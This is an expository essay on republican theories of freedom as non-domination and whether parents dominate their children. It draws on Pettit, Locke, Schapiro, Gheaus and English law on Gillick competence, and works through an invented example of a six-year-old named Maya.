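# Parents, guardians and freedom as non-domination

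## What is domination, and why are parents a hard case?

Republicanism, as political philosophers now use the word, is a theory of freedom. Republicans hold that a person is free when nobody else has unchecked power over them. They call this freedom non-domination and its opposite domination. They draw on Roman law and on writers such as Cicero, Machiavelli and James Harrington. The modern theory owes most to the historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit, whose book *Republicanism* (1997) contains the definition that later writers adopt, amend or attack.

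Republicans developed the theory for relations between adults: master and slave, king and subject, employer and worker, husband and wife under the old law of marriage. They have written far less about children. Gheaus (2020), in *Child-rearing With Minimal Domination*, finds this surprising, since raising a child gives some people extraordinary power over others, with the state's approval. Yet few people conclude that parents wrong their children simply by being in charge of them.

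### Pettit's definition

On Pettit's 1997 definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they have the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other person is in a position to make.

Interference covers more than force. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that someone interferes with you when they remove one of your options, replace it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresent it to you, or credibly threaten to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) entry gives the example of a bicycle. Crushing your bicycle removes your option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair. If you are easily cowed, telling you that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option.

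The definition, though, requires only the capacity to interfere. Suppose an employer could sack a worker for speaking out about the government but never does. In Pettit's view the employer still dominates the worker, who can speak only because the employer allows it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit compares such a person to a doorkeeper who can shut any door at will, even if every door is open. He adds that the doorkeeper must know about the power and hold it now, so the possibility that some strangers might one day band together against you is not yet domination. Parents meet both conditions, because they know what they can do to their children and can do it now.

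Pettit calls a power of interference arbitrary when nothing adequately checks it. He distinguishes this from a power of arbitrary interference, which sounds like a power to make bad decisions. The word "arbitrary" misleads people because an unchecked power need not be used randomly or unfairly. A slave who learns to predict his owner's moods is no freer for it, and someone who has never made a capricious decision can still hold arbitrary power.

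The last clause concerns the choices at stake. In his recent work Pettit says that domination becomes plainly objectionable when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a flourishing life in a given society, such as managing your own affairs, associating with others or moving house. He suggests that people have enough security in these choices when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Hardly any six-year-old could pass that test at home. But the clause is limited to choices that the other person is in a position to make, and Pettit holds that someone who lacks the capacity to take an option is not even a candidate for freedom in that choice. This limit matters a great deal for babies, who lack the capacity for most of these choices.

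### The slave with a kind master

The standard illustration of the theory is a slave whose owner is kind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* entry, the owner has a legal right to treat his slaves more or less as he pleases and could whip them on a whim, but he mostly leaves them alone. If freedom were simply the absence of interference, as in Isaiah Berlin's account of negative liberty, these slaves would have a good deal of it, and more than the slaves of a cruel owner. A slave who learned how to keep his owner happy, and so faced less and less interference, would be growing freer.

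Republicans find these results hard to believe. They accept that the flatterer is better off, but think his freedom would grow only if a change in law or custom reduced what the owner could do to him. They like to quote Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery: "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

An objection dating back to William Paley in 1785 holds that talk of domination merely restates a worry about how secure people are from interference. Pettit replies by returning to the kind master. A slave with an exceptionally benevolent owner can be fairly sure of being left alone, but he still has an owner. On this view, the remedy is to reduce the master's power over the slave rather than to make the master kinder.

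Parents are a hard case because the natural defence of them is that they love their children and would not hurt them, and republicans cannot accept that defence. If love cancelled domination, a slave-owner's affection would cancel it too, and republicans would lose the example on which their theory rests. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, Pettit accepts that, at least in a state of nature, where there is no law, caring and uncaring parents alike dominate their children; only an outside check can change that.

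### Three readings of "arbitrary"

What sort of check would do? Republicans disagree, and they have three main answers.

On one reading, power stops being arbitrary when effective rules, procedures or goals reliably control it and everyone concerned knows what they are. Frank Lovett is the leading defender of this reading, which is close to the traditional idea of the rule of law.

Another is that the people subject to the power must themselves control it, directly or indirectly. Pettit takes this view in his later work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism repeats his example of Andrea, who gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only at twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she pleads. When Bob refuses her the key that evening, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions.

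On the remaining answer, power is arbitrary when nothing compels its holder to track the interests of those under it. A kind master may serve his slaves' interests, but his power is still arbitrary because nothing makes him do so. Blunt (2015), in *On the Source, Site, and Modes of Domination*, attributes this view to Pettit's 1997 book and to most republicans. Part of this history conflicts with the encyclopedia entry, according to which Pettit never defined arbitrary power as unjust power, though some early passages may suggest that he did.

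The kind master therefore dominates his slaves on every reading. No known rules bind him, his slaves do not control him, and he is free to disregard their interests. The choice of reading often makes little difference for adults, but it matters a great deal for small children, because a two-year-old can neither know the rules nor use them to control anybody. Which reading suits a child is a separate dispute.

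### Children and slaves in Roman law

The comparison between children and slaves already appears in the legal texts from which republicans took their idea of freedom. The Digest is a compilation of earlier jurists' writings that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. In it the jurist Gaius divides people into the free and the enslaved, and then divides them again into those in their own power and those in someone else's. Slaves are in the power of their masters. Children born in lawful marriage are in the power of their father, a rule that Gaius describes as peculiar to Roman citizens.

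This paternal power had little to do with immaturity. It extended to grandchildren and great-grandchildren. A grown son could be a magistrate while still in his father's power, but a boy with no living father or grandfather was legally his own master even before puberty. A father who went mad kept his power. Whatever a son acquired belonged to his father, just as whatever a slave acquired belonged to the master. In *Having slaves and raising children*, a post on the blog Justice Everywhere, Gheaus notes that Roman fathers also had the legal power to kill their children and to sell them.

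In *Republican Children*, Brooks (2024) concludes that everyone in a Roman household except its head lived under domination. He also quotes Hegel, who thought the slave-like position of Roman children was one of the worst blots on the Roman legal code.

Modern republicans answer most complaints about Rome, such as its slavery and its subjection of women, by dropping the Romans' prejudices and extending Roman freedom to everybody. This answer doesn't work for children, because nobody proposes to put a toddler in her own power. Some version of the Roman category of people under someone else's power therefore has to stay.

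Republicans also cannot comfortably leave children out of the theory. Pettit likes to cite Cicero's remark about liberty that "if it isn't equal throughout, it isn't liberty at all", but Brooks points out that he also says his conception of the citizenry does not include children. Brooks calls this a "child justice gap", and it is awkward for republicans because rival theories do not have it. If freedom is non-interference, then stopping a child from doing something reduces her freedom just as it would an adult's, whether or not there was good reason to stop her. If domination is as great an evil as republicans say, one would expect them to protect the most vulnerable people from it first.

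### What parents may decide

Modern parents cannot kill or sell anyone, and their authority runs out when the child comes of age. What they keep is still a great deal. Putting together what Brooks and Gheaus describe, parents ordinarily decide:

- where the child lives, and with whom;
- what she eats, and whether she grows up vegetarian;
- what the rules of the house are, and how they will punish her for breaking them;
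- which school she attends;
- which religion she grows up in, if any, including rites such as circumcision that alter the body for good;
- what medical care she receives, with some power to refuse treatment that doctors recommend;
- which other people she may see, including people she loves.

The law varies from country to country, but parents who seriously endanger a child can lose her. Gheaus observes that this protects children only against the very worst care, and not reliably even against that. Otherwise, parents have wide discretion. Those who have a child by birth do not have to pass a test of competence, as adopters must. They remain her parents in this role even when someone else looks after her for the afternoon. And a child cannot leave everyone who is raising her without enormous harm to herself.

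Brooks adds that many of these decisions, such as whether to raise a child as a vegetarian or in an organised religion, have no obvious right answer. No republican would let one adult make such decisions for another.

In an invented case, six-year-old Maya lives with her mother and father, who are affectionate, fairly patient and no more selfish than most people. The law where they live lets her parents decide four matters.

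They have had her vaccinated, after some hesitation. They could have refused.

They are bringing her up in their own religion. They could have picked another, or none.

Maya's parents have sent her to a small school across town. She wanted to go to the one round the corner, where her best friend goes, and they heard her out before deciding against it.

They also let Maya spend one Saturday a month with her former nanny, who looked after her until she was five and whom she adores. They find the visits a nuisance, and if they ended them, neither Maya nor the nanny could appeal to anyone.

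Maya's parents have plainly overruled her wishes only about the school. On the vaccine and the visits, they look much more like the kind master, because they have the power to set back her interests but happen not to use it. Pettit's definition seems to cover both cases, since it concerns what they are able to do. It is doubtful, though, whether all of these are choices Maya is in a position to make, as the definition requires. She knows very well whom she wants to see on Saturday, but at six she can hardly weigh up a vaccine.

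### Three claims that cannot all be true

The difficulty comes down to three claims:

1. Unchecked power over a person is domination.
2. Domination always wrongs the person who suffers it.
3. Ordinary parents hold unchecked power over their children without wronging them.

Each of these claims is plausible, but they cannot all be true. If Maya's parents hold unchecked power over her, and such power is domination, then they dominate her. If domination always wrongs its victim, they wrong her. But they are ordinary parents, and ordinary parents are assumed not to wrong their children.

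The example of the kind master supports the claim that unchecked power is domination, because anyone who rejects the claim needs another explanation of why the master's slaves are not free.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the literature, theorists tend to agree that domination is unjust and gives its victims cause for resentment, though they assume this more often than they explain it, probably because they have slavery and tyranny in mind. Pettit argues that a person can have a genuine complaint of domination even when nobody is to blame, and that the complaint may be one to bring to the state, which can put things right. So Maya might have a grievance against the law that gives her parents such wide powers, but none against her parents for having them. She would still have a grievance, though, and most people do not think that a child of loving parents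 has one merely because the parents are in charge.

The view that ordinary parents are innocent rests on more than sentiment. In a post on slavery and child-rearing, Gheaus points out that a benevolent slave-owner who is persuaded by Pettit can free his slaves, but a parent who is persuaded has no similar option, because handing her child over to the state would hardly serve the child's interests overall. If Maya's parents were wronging her, it would be a strange sort of wrong, since they could stop only by harming her. This doesn't prove that they hold the right amount of power, however, and Gheaus thinks that parents today hold far too much.

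Those who see a child as someone still developing the capacity to choose reject the claim that unchecked power over a person is always domination. Those who would bind parents to the child's interests, or put them under the oversight of law and state, reject the claim that parents who do no wrong hold unchecked power. Those who would share a child's care among several adults expect some domination to remain in even the best upbringing, so they reject the claim that domination always wrongs the person subject to it.

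## Can someone who cannot yet choose for themselves be dominated?

The quickest way out of the problem is to deny that parents can dominate a small child at all. The last clause of Pettit's definition suggests a short argument for this:

1. To dominate someone is to have unchecked power over choices that they are in a position to make.
2. An infant is not in a position to make any choices.
3. So nobody dominates an infant.

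If the argument works, unchecked power over a person is not always domination, and loving parents do not have to justify their power over their children, at least while the children are very young.

Suppose that six-year-old Maya has a two-week-old brother, and their parents can refuse him a vaccine. Pettit describes a choice as a set of options that are up to the agent, who can realise them or not as they wish, but whether to have a vaccine is not up to a two-week-old. A slave whose master vanished could leave, but if the baby's parents vanished, he still couldn't choose whether to be vaccinated.

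A newborn may not be capable of being dominated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on domination, republicans tend to hold that you can be dominated only if you have a general ability to act intentionally, on the basis of your beliefs and desires. A baby who cries when he is hungry probably isn't acting intentionally in this sense yet.

The argument has to be about children's ability to choose, though, and this is easily confused with who has the authority to choose for them. Brooks quotes the legal theorist Malcolm Thorburn, who says that the decisions parents make for children were never up to the children. If that means only that law and custom give these decisions to parents, it does not rule out domination, because law and custom also gave a slave's decisions to his master, and the master still dominated him.

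### Mill and Pettit on who counts

Philosophers of freedom have often left children out. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrain people against their will only to prevent harm to others, but he limited this principle to "human beings in the maturity of their faculties". Children still need looking after, he wrote, so others must protect them from their own actions as well as from injury by anyone else.

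Mill's exclusion of children is weaker than the argument from incapacity. He held that adults may restrain a child for her own good, though they may not do this to one another. It doesn't follow that a father who locks his daughter in her room leaves her liberty untouched. Mill also thought children had a claim to protection from injury, and nothing in the passage exempts injury by parents.

Pettit's remark that his conception of the citizenry leaves out children doesn't show that they can't be dominated either, though it looks like a closer source for that view. A person can be in somebody's power whether or not they belong to the group that controls the state. Roman slaves, the standard example of dominated people, were not citizens.

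### How big is the gap?

In complaining of a "child justice gap", Brooks separates the question whether Pettit's theory does leave children out from the question whether it has to. If it has to, republicans can either say nothing about some of the people most subject to others' power, or admit that parents dominate children and make an exception for them. Brooks thinks the exception would be damaging too, since republicans would have to explain why domination is an evil for a woman of thirty but not for a girl of eight. (His own view is that they can avoid the exception if citizens control the limits of parental authority.)

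The gap is probably smaller than Brooks suggests. He quotes a passage from Pettit's *Republicanism* on the "special position" of children, who need discipline and education and so cannot have the same opportunities as adults. Pettit adds that children should still enjoy the standard intensity of non-domination, meaning they should be as well protected against arbitrary power as anyone else. Brooks takes the passage to allow limited domination of children.

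But Pettit used "intensity" in a technical sense. Pettit (2010), in *Liberdade como antipoder*, the Portuguese translation of a 1996 paper, distinguishes the intensity of domination, which is how arbitrary the power is, from its extent, which is how much of a person's life it covers. On this reading, the passage does not leave children out, because it gives them the same protection against arbitrary power as adults, though fewer choices.

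Brooks's claim that rival theories have no such gap is doubtful for newborns. Isaiah Berlin, as Brooks quotes him, holds that you lack freedom when other people prevent you from attaining a goal. A two-week-old has hardly any goals to frustrate, so if the republican theory has a gap at birth, the theory of freedom as non-interference has one too.

### Why Pettit and Lovett count children in

Pettit's 1996 paper makes it hard to use his definition to exclude children in general. It contains the clause about choices the other person is in a position to make, but a few pages later Pettit lists people who hold subjugating power over others, starting with parents in places that have no culture of children's rights and no proper guard against child abuse. Husbands, employers, creditors and police officers follow. *Republican Families?*, by Gheaus, reports that Frank Lovett also thinks children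 can be dominated.

They could both be wrong, but republican freedom seems to require little of the person who has it. In the same paper, Pettit contrasts it with freedom as self-mastery. On the republican view, I am free so long as nobody is my master, even if I lack the will and the wisdom to govern myself. Gheaus takes a similar point from the philosopher Victoria Costa. A person can enjoy non-domination without being autonomous, because autonomy is a capacity that someone has to develop, whereas non-domination is only the absence of a certain relationship with other people.

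Costa's point answers the view that immaturity alone rules a child out, but it doesn't settle the case of the newborn. A stone also stands in no relationship of domination, and nobody thinks that stones have anything to lose. To show that a baby can lose non-domination, one has to show that a baby can be dominated, which the argument from incapacity denies.

A baby's ignorance does not by itself rule out domination, since Pettit holds that people can be dominated without knowing it. Someone who learns only afterwards that they were in another's power will realise they were not fully free at the time. An adult might well see parts of her childhood this way.

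### Which choices can a child make?

According to Pettit, the most important point about the clause on choices is that it covers only certain choices. A husband may dominate his wife only at home, and an employer may dominate a worker only at work. So we have to ask what a particular child can choose about, rather than whether children can choose in general.

A ten-year-old can't weigh up a course of chemotherapy, but she can decide which friend to sit with, what to read, whether to keep up the violin and whether to tell her grandmother what goes on at home. Her parents can interfere with all of these choices. Maya is only six, but whether to spend Saturdays with her nanny is also a choice of this kind.

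Children also make major choices. Gheaus mentions that when a young child runs away from home, the state helps her parents get her back. That may be right, but the child chose to run away, and her parents have the power, with the state's help, to undo that choice.

Gheaus argues that because autonomy develops gradually, more and more of a child's choices deserve protection as the child grows. She assumes that children are persons whose interests matter as much as adults' do. This means that republicans cannot dismiss concerns about power over children on the ground that children matter less. But it doesn't by itself refute the argument from incapacity, since an adult in a coma is a person too.

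By the age of fifteen, the exclusion hardly applies. A girl of that age may have firm views about religion, her school and whom she goes out with, and she can act on them unless somebody stops her.

### Does a bad choice count?

A defender of the exclusion could reply that a child doesn't understand what she is choosing. Perhaps being in a position to make a choice means being able to make it competently, in which case the ten-year-old is in that position less often than it seems.

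In *Disability and Domination*, O'Shea answers the same objection about adults with mental disorders or cognitive disabilities. Critics had argued to him that talk of domination is pointless for people who cannot make the choices republicans want to protect. He first points out that many people with a psychiatric diagnosis make decisions as well as anyone. For the rest, he distinguishes being unable to choose competently from being unable to choose at all. Disorder and disability typically damage competence, and only some people with the most profound disabilities may be unable to make any choice.

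O'Shea therefore recommends that republicans count choices of any kind. If they counted only competent choices, people discussing political freedom would overlook the wishes of everyone who failed the test. Others have long excluded and abused these people, so he thinks it safer to protect too many choices than too few. He allows that others may sometimes override a choice even when it counts. He notes that Pettit seems to want a stricter test, because in a later book Pettit expects a free person to have a satisfactory degree of rational control. That is hard to reconcile with Pettit's earlier statement that a person can be free without the wisdom to govern himself.

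The answer works for most children. A two-year-old who refuses to wear a coat in the snow is making a choice, even if it is a bad one. Her father may be quite right to put the coat on her anyway, but he is still interfering with her choice.

O'Shea's reasons apply less well to children than his distinction does. He worries about denying adults an equal political status, and nobody proposes giving toddlers that status. Claims of incapacity also deserve less suspicion when they concern small children. Julia Hermann, commenting on a post by Gheaus at Justice Everywhere, observes that people were mistaken in thinking that slaves lacked certain capacities, whereas children really do differ from adults. Caution about such claims still makes sense for older children, if only because the adults who judge whether a child is fit to make a decision are often the ones who will make it if she is judged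 unfit.

The answer does not help with a newborn. O'Shea leaves open the possibility that nobody can dominate a person who cannot make even an incompetent choice, and Maya's brother seems to be such a person, though he won't be for long. The exclusion ends in one area of life after another, starting when babies begin to do things on purpose, and republicans have no special knowledge of when that is.

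Parents can act today on choices that their son will face in fifteen years, for instance by having him circumcised. Pettit counts removing an option as interference, and nothing in his account obviously requires the interference and the choice to happen at the same time. If someone sells your car while you are asleep, they have interfered with your plans for the morning. So the parents of a newborn already have power over choices that he will one day be able to make. It is less clear that this makes the baby dominated, rather than the teenager he will become, and this argument doesn't cover an hour of needless hunger that he will never remember.

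### Power over a newborn

The Roman father, who could lawfully kill his children, is a hard case for the view that people who cannot yet choose cannot be dominated. On that view, he did not dominate his newborn son but began to some months later, when the boy started reaching for things. It is very hard to believe that his power was unobjectionable until then.

Gheaus holds that children who cannot yet choose can still be dominated, because she ties domination to the child's interests instead of the child's choices, and even a newborn has interests. She leaves aside whether domination is a loss of freedom, since she thinks it objectionable either way. The drawback is that "domination" then covers two different complaints. The slave's complaint is that he is not free to run his own life, while the newborn's concerns its interests, since it could not yet run its own life anyway.

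One could also speak of vulnerability instead of domination. Lotz (2017) draws on Robert Goodin's account, on which the more of my interests depend on outcomes you control, the more vulnerable I am to you. Lotz also quotes Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who say that parents have the power of life or death over their children and that young children have no such power in return. By Goodin's measure, hardly anyone is more vulnerable than a newborn, even if his parents do him no harm.

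Vulnerability is not a wrong in itself, however. A patient under anaesthetic is extremely vulnerable to her surgeon, but she has no complaint if the surgeon is competent and accountable. Control over a helpless person seems objectionable when it goes beyond what could be justified. In her post at Justice Everywhere, Gheaus says that one need not be a republican to object to legal rights to such control. The objection applies even if the victim has no choices and no one has yet misused the rights. Maya's parents need a justification for their right to refuse her brother a vaccine, whether or not the right amounts to domination.

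## Does raising a child to be an independent adult justify power over the child?

The usual justification is that children grow up. Somebody has to run Maya's life and her brother's for now, and if their parents do it well, the two of them will eventually run their own. On this argument, power over a child is legitimate when it meets three conditions:

1. It ends once the child can govern herself.
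2. Its holders use it to help her get there.
3. It shrinks along the way, as she becomes able to decide more for herself.

A slave-owner's power meets none of these conditions. Even if he is fond of his slaves, he isn't preparing them to manage without him. The argument therefore gives republicans a way to distinguish parents from kind masters that doesn't depend on affection.

### Locke against Filmer

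John Locke gave the argument its classic form in *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, a royalist who traced the authority of kings back to Adam's authority over his children. Locke answered that a father's power differs from a king's, and that fathers never had the absolute power Filmer wanted kings to inherit.

Locke derives parents' power over their children from the duty to feed and educate them, which parents have because children are born weak and ignorant. He concedes that children are not born in a state of equality with adults, but he thinks they are meant to reach it. He compares their subjection to an infant's swaddling clothes, which loosen as the child grows and finally drop off. English law in Locke's day ended this subjection at twenty-one, or sooner in some cases.

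If parents have power over a child because they have a duty to raise her, that duty limits the power. A mother has it as much as a father, which is why Locke prefers to call it parental rather than paternal. A father who stops looking after his child loses it, and a man who takes in an abandoned child acquires it. It never extends to the child's life, or to property she has earned or others have given her. The Roman father's power, which covered his son's earnings and could last until the father died, meets almost none of these conditions.

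Locke also argued that someone can be under government as a child without losing the freedom he is due as an adult. If Filmer were right and Adam's heir inherited the throne at birth, the baby would still have to obey his mother, nurse and tutors. They would be preparing him to rule his kingdom, and nobody would think they had taken it from him.

This is a good reply to Filmer, but it doesn't show whether the baby is safe with the people looking after him. Edward V became king of England in 1483, aged twelve, with his uncle as protector. Within three months his uncle had taken the crown, and the boy later disappeared.

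### Power that aims to end itself

Pettit's passage on the special position of children follows Locke's pattern, since the point of discipline is to let them enjoy non-domination as adults. He also puts two constraints on parents and teachers, which Wu quotes in *Republican Freedom Against Pluralism* (2016). They must seek to advance the children's relevant interests, and they must do so by "non-idiosyncratic lights", meaning ordinary ideas of what is good for a child rather than a private theory. Pettit holds that even a lot of interference within these limits is not domination.

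Wu objects that this lets social consensus settle what good parenting is, when people can reasonably disagree about it. This is a real difficulty for Maya's religious upbringing, but a less serious one for the aim of independence, since parents who disagree about God mostly agree that a daughter of twenty-five should be able to look after herself. Exceptions include religious communities that would prefer their children never learn to live anywhere else.

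In *Not Just Deserts* (1990), a book on criminal justice, Pettit and the criminologist John Braithwaite had already suggested that parents who want a child to feel independent should bind themselves by a maxim that limits their own decisions. Their reason, which Brooks quotes, is that the child must know he has "more-or-less unconditional sovereignty" in some domain, however small. A boy who may choose his own clothes unless his mother sees a reason to object still chooses only with her permission, much like the worker who can speak out only because his employer lets him.

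Brooks takes the example to show that parents who accept such constraints do not hold arbitrary power. That does not seem to follow, because these parents impose the constraints on themselves and can drop them after a bad day. A kind master could let his slaves run a garden as they liked on the same terms. For the boy's domain to be secure, someone else would have to hold his parents to the constraints.

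In *The Forms of Power* (1990), the American philosopher Thomas Wartenberg calls power transformative when its holder uses it to give the other person abilities that will make the power unnecessary. Parents and teachers are the obvious examples. The idea is useful because it lets us judge parents' power by whether the child is becoming more capable. If Maya is no better able to run her life at sixteen than she was at ten, something has gone wrong, even if she is happy and her parents adore her.

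### Why not just give children advice?

The argument so far shows that children need help, but people can help children without having power over them. Adults who can't follow tax law hire an accountant and still decide what to do with their money. Howard Cohen, who wanted equal rights for children, proposed in 1980 that children should have such advisers from a very young age. He admitted that children often choose badly, but denied that this gives anyone the right to choose for them. Robert Noggle observes in *Special Agents* (2002) that we routinely subject children to a relationship that would count as paternalistic oppression if we subjected adults to it.

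Tamar Schapiro, in *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), agrees with Cohen that making bad choices isn't enough to justify putting someone under another's authority, since an injured adult may refuse treatment that would save his life, and an illiterate one may decline to learn to read. In her view, the better defence of adult authority is that children cannot yet make choices, good or bad, that are fully their own.

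Schapiro compares childhood to severe depression. Suppose your friend falls ill and sets out to resign from a job she normally enjoys. If you offered to drive her to work but took her somewhere more cheerful instead, you might not be overriding her, because she is not herself and her decisions don't really speak for her. Schapiro suggests that a child's decisions don't really speak for her either, because she is not yet herself. In an earlier paper, *What Is a Child?* (1999), Schapiro likened a child to a territory with no government. The child has many desires but no settled character with the authority to rule on them, and she develops that character partly through play, by trying on different selves.

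This doesn't entitle adults to do what they like. If a child can't yet govern herself, Schapiro says, rule by adults is just as alien to her as rule by her own impulses, and adults have to make their rule better than that. They must protect her interests and promote her ability to govern herself, so treating her kindly while keeping her infantile is not enough. As far as possible, they must also give reasons that have the form of a principle, even when she is too young to follow them. For example, "nobody in this house stays up late on a school night" counts as such a reason, but "because I said so" doesn't.

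Critics have challenged the line between child and adult. PLATO's *what is a child*, a blog post from an organisation that promotes philosophy for children, points out that some people over twenty-one have no settled character and some people under seventeen do. Schroeder (2020), in *Treating like a child*, makes the same point. Schapiro describes adolescents as people in search of themselves, but so are many people in their twenties and anyone having a mid-life crisis. If searching for yourself makes your choices not quite yours, the same reasoning could justify managing the choices of some forty-year-olds.

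Schroeder concludes that parents may treat a child paternalistically because of their relationship with her, not because of her status as a child. This explains why a stranger may not send Maya to bed, which Schapiro's account leaves open. But it is less help to someone worried about domination, since the closeness of the relationship is what gives parents so much power.

The objection about the line between child and adult is a good one, but it need not defeat the argument from development. Lawmakers may pick eighteen for convenience, as long as decisions pass to the child gradually before then. In 1999 Schapiro held that children acquire authority over one area of life at a time, but by 2003 she thought that adults keep general authority throughout childhood and should grant freedoms according to how well the child is likely to use them. Her example is a father who lets his two-year-old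 choose her pyjamas but stands ready to insist on warmer ones. She says he is doling out the choice as if it were a mere privilege. Republicans have reason to prefer her earlier view, because on the later one even a sensible fifteen-year-old holds all her freedoms at an adult's discretion.

### Maya at four, ten and sixteen

Maya's parents decide about her vaccinations, her religion, her school and her visits to her former nanny. If parents' power should shrink as a child matures, she should take over these decisions at different times, roughly as follows.

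| Decision | At four | At ten | At sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | Her parents decide | Her parents decide, and explain why | Maya decides |
| Religion | Her parents bring her up in theirs | Maya decides what she believes and says; her parents may still take her along | Maya decides |
| School | Her parents decide | Her parents decide, after hearing her | Maya decides, within what they can afford |
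| Time with the nanny | Her parents decide | Maya decides, unless there is a danger | Maya decides |

At four, when the nanny still looks after her, Maya can't take over any of these decisions. She decides smaller things, such as what to play in the afternoon and which of two warm jumpers to wear.

By ten, the visits should be hers. She has known the nanny for most of her life, she understands what an afternoon together involves, and she can correct a mistake by staying at home next month. If her parents want to keep the power to stop the visits, they need a reason connected with her immaturity, such as signs that the nanny is manipulating her in ways she can't see. It isn't enough that they find the visits a nuisance, because sparing themselves trouble does nothing for her independence. They might reasonably refuse to drive her there every time. (If there is no bus, of course, refusing to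 drive a ten-year-old comes close to forbidding the visit.)

Choosing a school is harder. At ten, Maya knows whom she wants to sit next to, but the choice will affect her for years in ways she can hardly foresee. Her parents can keep this decision if they can say what she is not yet able to judge. They could point out that the other school has no science teacher, but it would not be enough to say that her cousins all went to this one.

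When Maya is sixteen, her parents bear a much heavier burden of proof. To keep deciding any of the four matters for her, they must show that she in particular cannot decide it herself, perhaps because she is seriously ill or controlled by someone else. They can't rely on her living in their home, or on a hunch that she will choose badly, since plenty of adults choose badly too.

Parents can also get all of this right in practice while keeping the legal power to stop the visits, as long as they never use it. But the third condition requires them to lose the power itself, which good parents cannot bring about on their own.

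### When English law lets a child decide

English law has a rule that takes a power away from parents in this way. In 1980 the British health department advised doctors that they could, in exceptional cases, prescribe contraception to a girl under sixteen without her parents' consent. Victoria Gillick, who had five daughters, asked the courts to declare the advice unlawful. In 1985 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against her by three votes to two.

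Lord Scarman, one of the majority in Gillick, held that parents lose the right to decide about a child's medical treatment when the child has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what is proposed. Lawyers call such a child Gillick competent. Lord Fraser endorsed an earlier judge's description of parental authority, which "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice". Locke similarly compared children's subjection to their parents to swaddling clothes, which loosen and finally drop off as the child grows up.

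The test has no fixed age and applies to one decision at a time. A girl of thirteen may be competent to accept a vaccine but not to decide about heart surgery. This approach is much closer to Schapiro's 1999 view than to her later one. A doctor usually applies the test, so parents do not decide whether their own power has ended.

The rule is weaker when a child says no. In 1992 the Court of Appeal approved moving a sixteen-year-old with anorexia to a specialist unit against her wishes, even though a statute already let people her age consent to treatment as adults do. So a young person in England may gain the power to accept treatment years before anyone has to respect her refusal. Judges understandably don't want children to die. But if a girl understands a treatment well enough to accept it, she presumably understands it well enough to refuse it, and an adult may refuse it even if she will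 die. The judges seem to be protecting the girl's welfare, and the argument from development doesn't explain why her welfare should outweigh her decision at sixteen but not at eighteen.

### Children who never become independent

Some children die young, and others have disabilities that mean they will always need a guardian. If raising a child to be an independent adult justifies parents' power, it is hard to see what justifies their power over these children.

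One reply is that parents need only aim at independence, which they can't guarantee. If Maya dies in an accident at twelve, her parents did nothing wrong by making her learn fractions. That is true, but the reply doesn't cover a seven-year-old who everyone knows will not live to be ten. Her parents still have to decide about her medicines and bedtime, and they can't do so for the sake of an adult who will never exist.

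Gheaus, in *Children's Vulnerability and Legitimate Authority Over Children*, rejects the idea that childhood is merely preparation for adulthood. She describes goods that only children can fully enjoy, such as discovering the world, making art, asking philosophical questions and experimenting with who they are. These have value whether or not they contribute to the child's development. An upbringing directed entirely at the future adult could neglect them. For a dying child, such an upbringing would leave out nearly everything that matters.

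The argument from development therefore can't be the whole justification of parental power, even for healthy children. Part of it has to come from their present needs. The requirement that power should shrink survives, however. In her article on minimal domination, Gheaus says that children have an interest in deciding for themselves in line with whatever autonomy they already have, as well as an interest in becoming autonomous later. A dying girl of nine who can choose who sits with her should get to choose. (Locke thought that people who never reach the age of reason stay under their parents' government for good, but guardianship of adults raises problems of its own.)

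### The grateful adult

An adult's own view of her upbringing can seem to settle doubts about it. If Maya at thirty is glad that her parents sent her to the school across town, it seems odd to keep complaining on her behalf.

Parents help to shape the adult who later judges how they raised her. Schroeder writes that people in a close, forward-looking relationship can "cause and constitute one another as persons", and so can affect which choices will suit the person one of them becomes. He thinks this helps make parental paternalism acceptable. It should also make us suspicious of a grown child's gratitude, because the parents who indoctrinate their children most thoroughly may get the warmest thanks. A slave who had learned from birth that slavery was natural might thank his master too.

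The best reply is to ask whether Maya could have disapproved. If she met people who lived differently, was taught to ask for reasons, and could have given up her parents' religion without losing her relationship with them, then her approval is decent evidence, because she was in a position to withhold it. Parents still choose much of what goes into that education, so they always have some influence. But a child who has learned to criticise arguments can also criticise those of the people who taught her.

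### Raised in someone else's religion

In *Justice and Legitimacy in Upbringing* (2006), as Gheaus summarises it, Matthew Clayton argues that even children who become fully autonomous can object in retrospect to how their parents treated them. In his view, parents should teach a child to respect other people's rights, but they may not deliberately enrol her in a controversial view of the good life, such as a particular religion. If they do, and she later rejects it, she can complain that she had to live by values that were never hers, and that her parents used her to express their own.

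This is awkward for the argument from development, because Maya's upbringing could pass all three of its tests. Her parents' power shrank on schedule and ended, and she became independent. Clayton objects to how they used that power while they had it.

Parents can answer that no childhood is neutral. A family has to speak some language, eat some food and do something on holy days, and a child whose parents hid their faith from her would not know a large part of who they are. Gheaus gives this some support by arguing that children need intimacy with the people who raise them, and that intimacy requires a shared life, which parents must be free to shape to some extent by their own tastes.

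The answer justifies sharing a religion with a child, but not everything that parents do in the religion's name. Maya's parents can take her to festivals and tell her what they believe without requiring her to profess it. They can be close to her without a rite that permanently marks her body, and without punishing her for doubts. Gheaus takes no position on whether children have the interest that Clayton describes, but she says that if they do, parents who coerce or manipulate a child into a way of life dominate her, at least when her well-being doesn't require it. Even on the more lenient view, aiming at a child's independence doesn't justify everything compatible with it.

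### A good aim is not a check

Locke did not worry much about parents abusing their power because, he wrote, God had given them such tenderness for their children that they were more likely to be too soft than too severe. The political theorist John Ferejohn, writing about Pettit in 2001, also relies on the virtue of parents. Gheaus replies that the evidence on abuse, neglect and runaway children shows how unreliable that virtue is, and even if parents were reliably virtuous, this would be the same argument used to defend the kind master.

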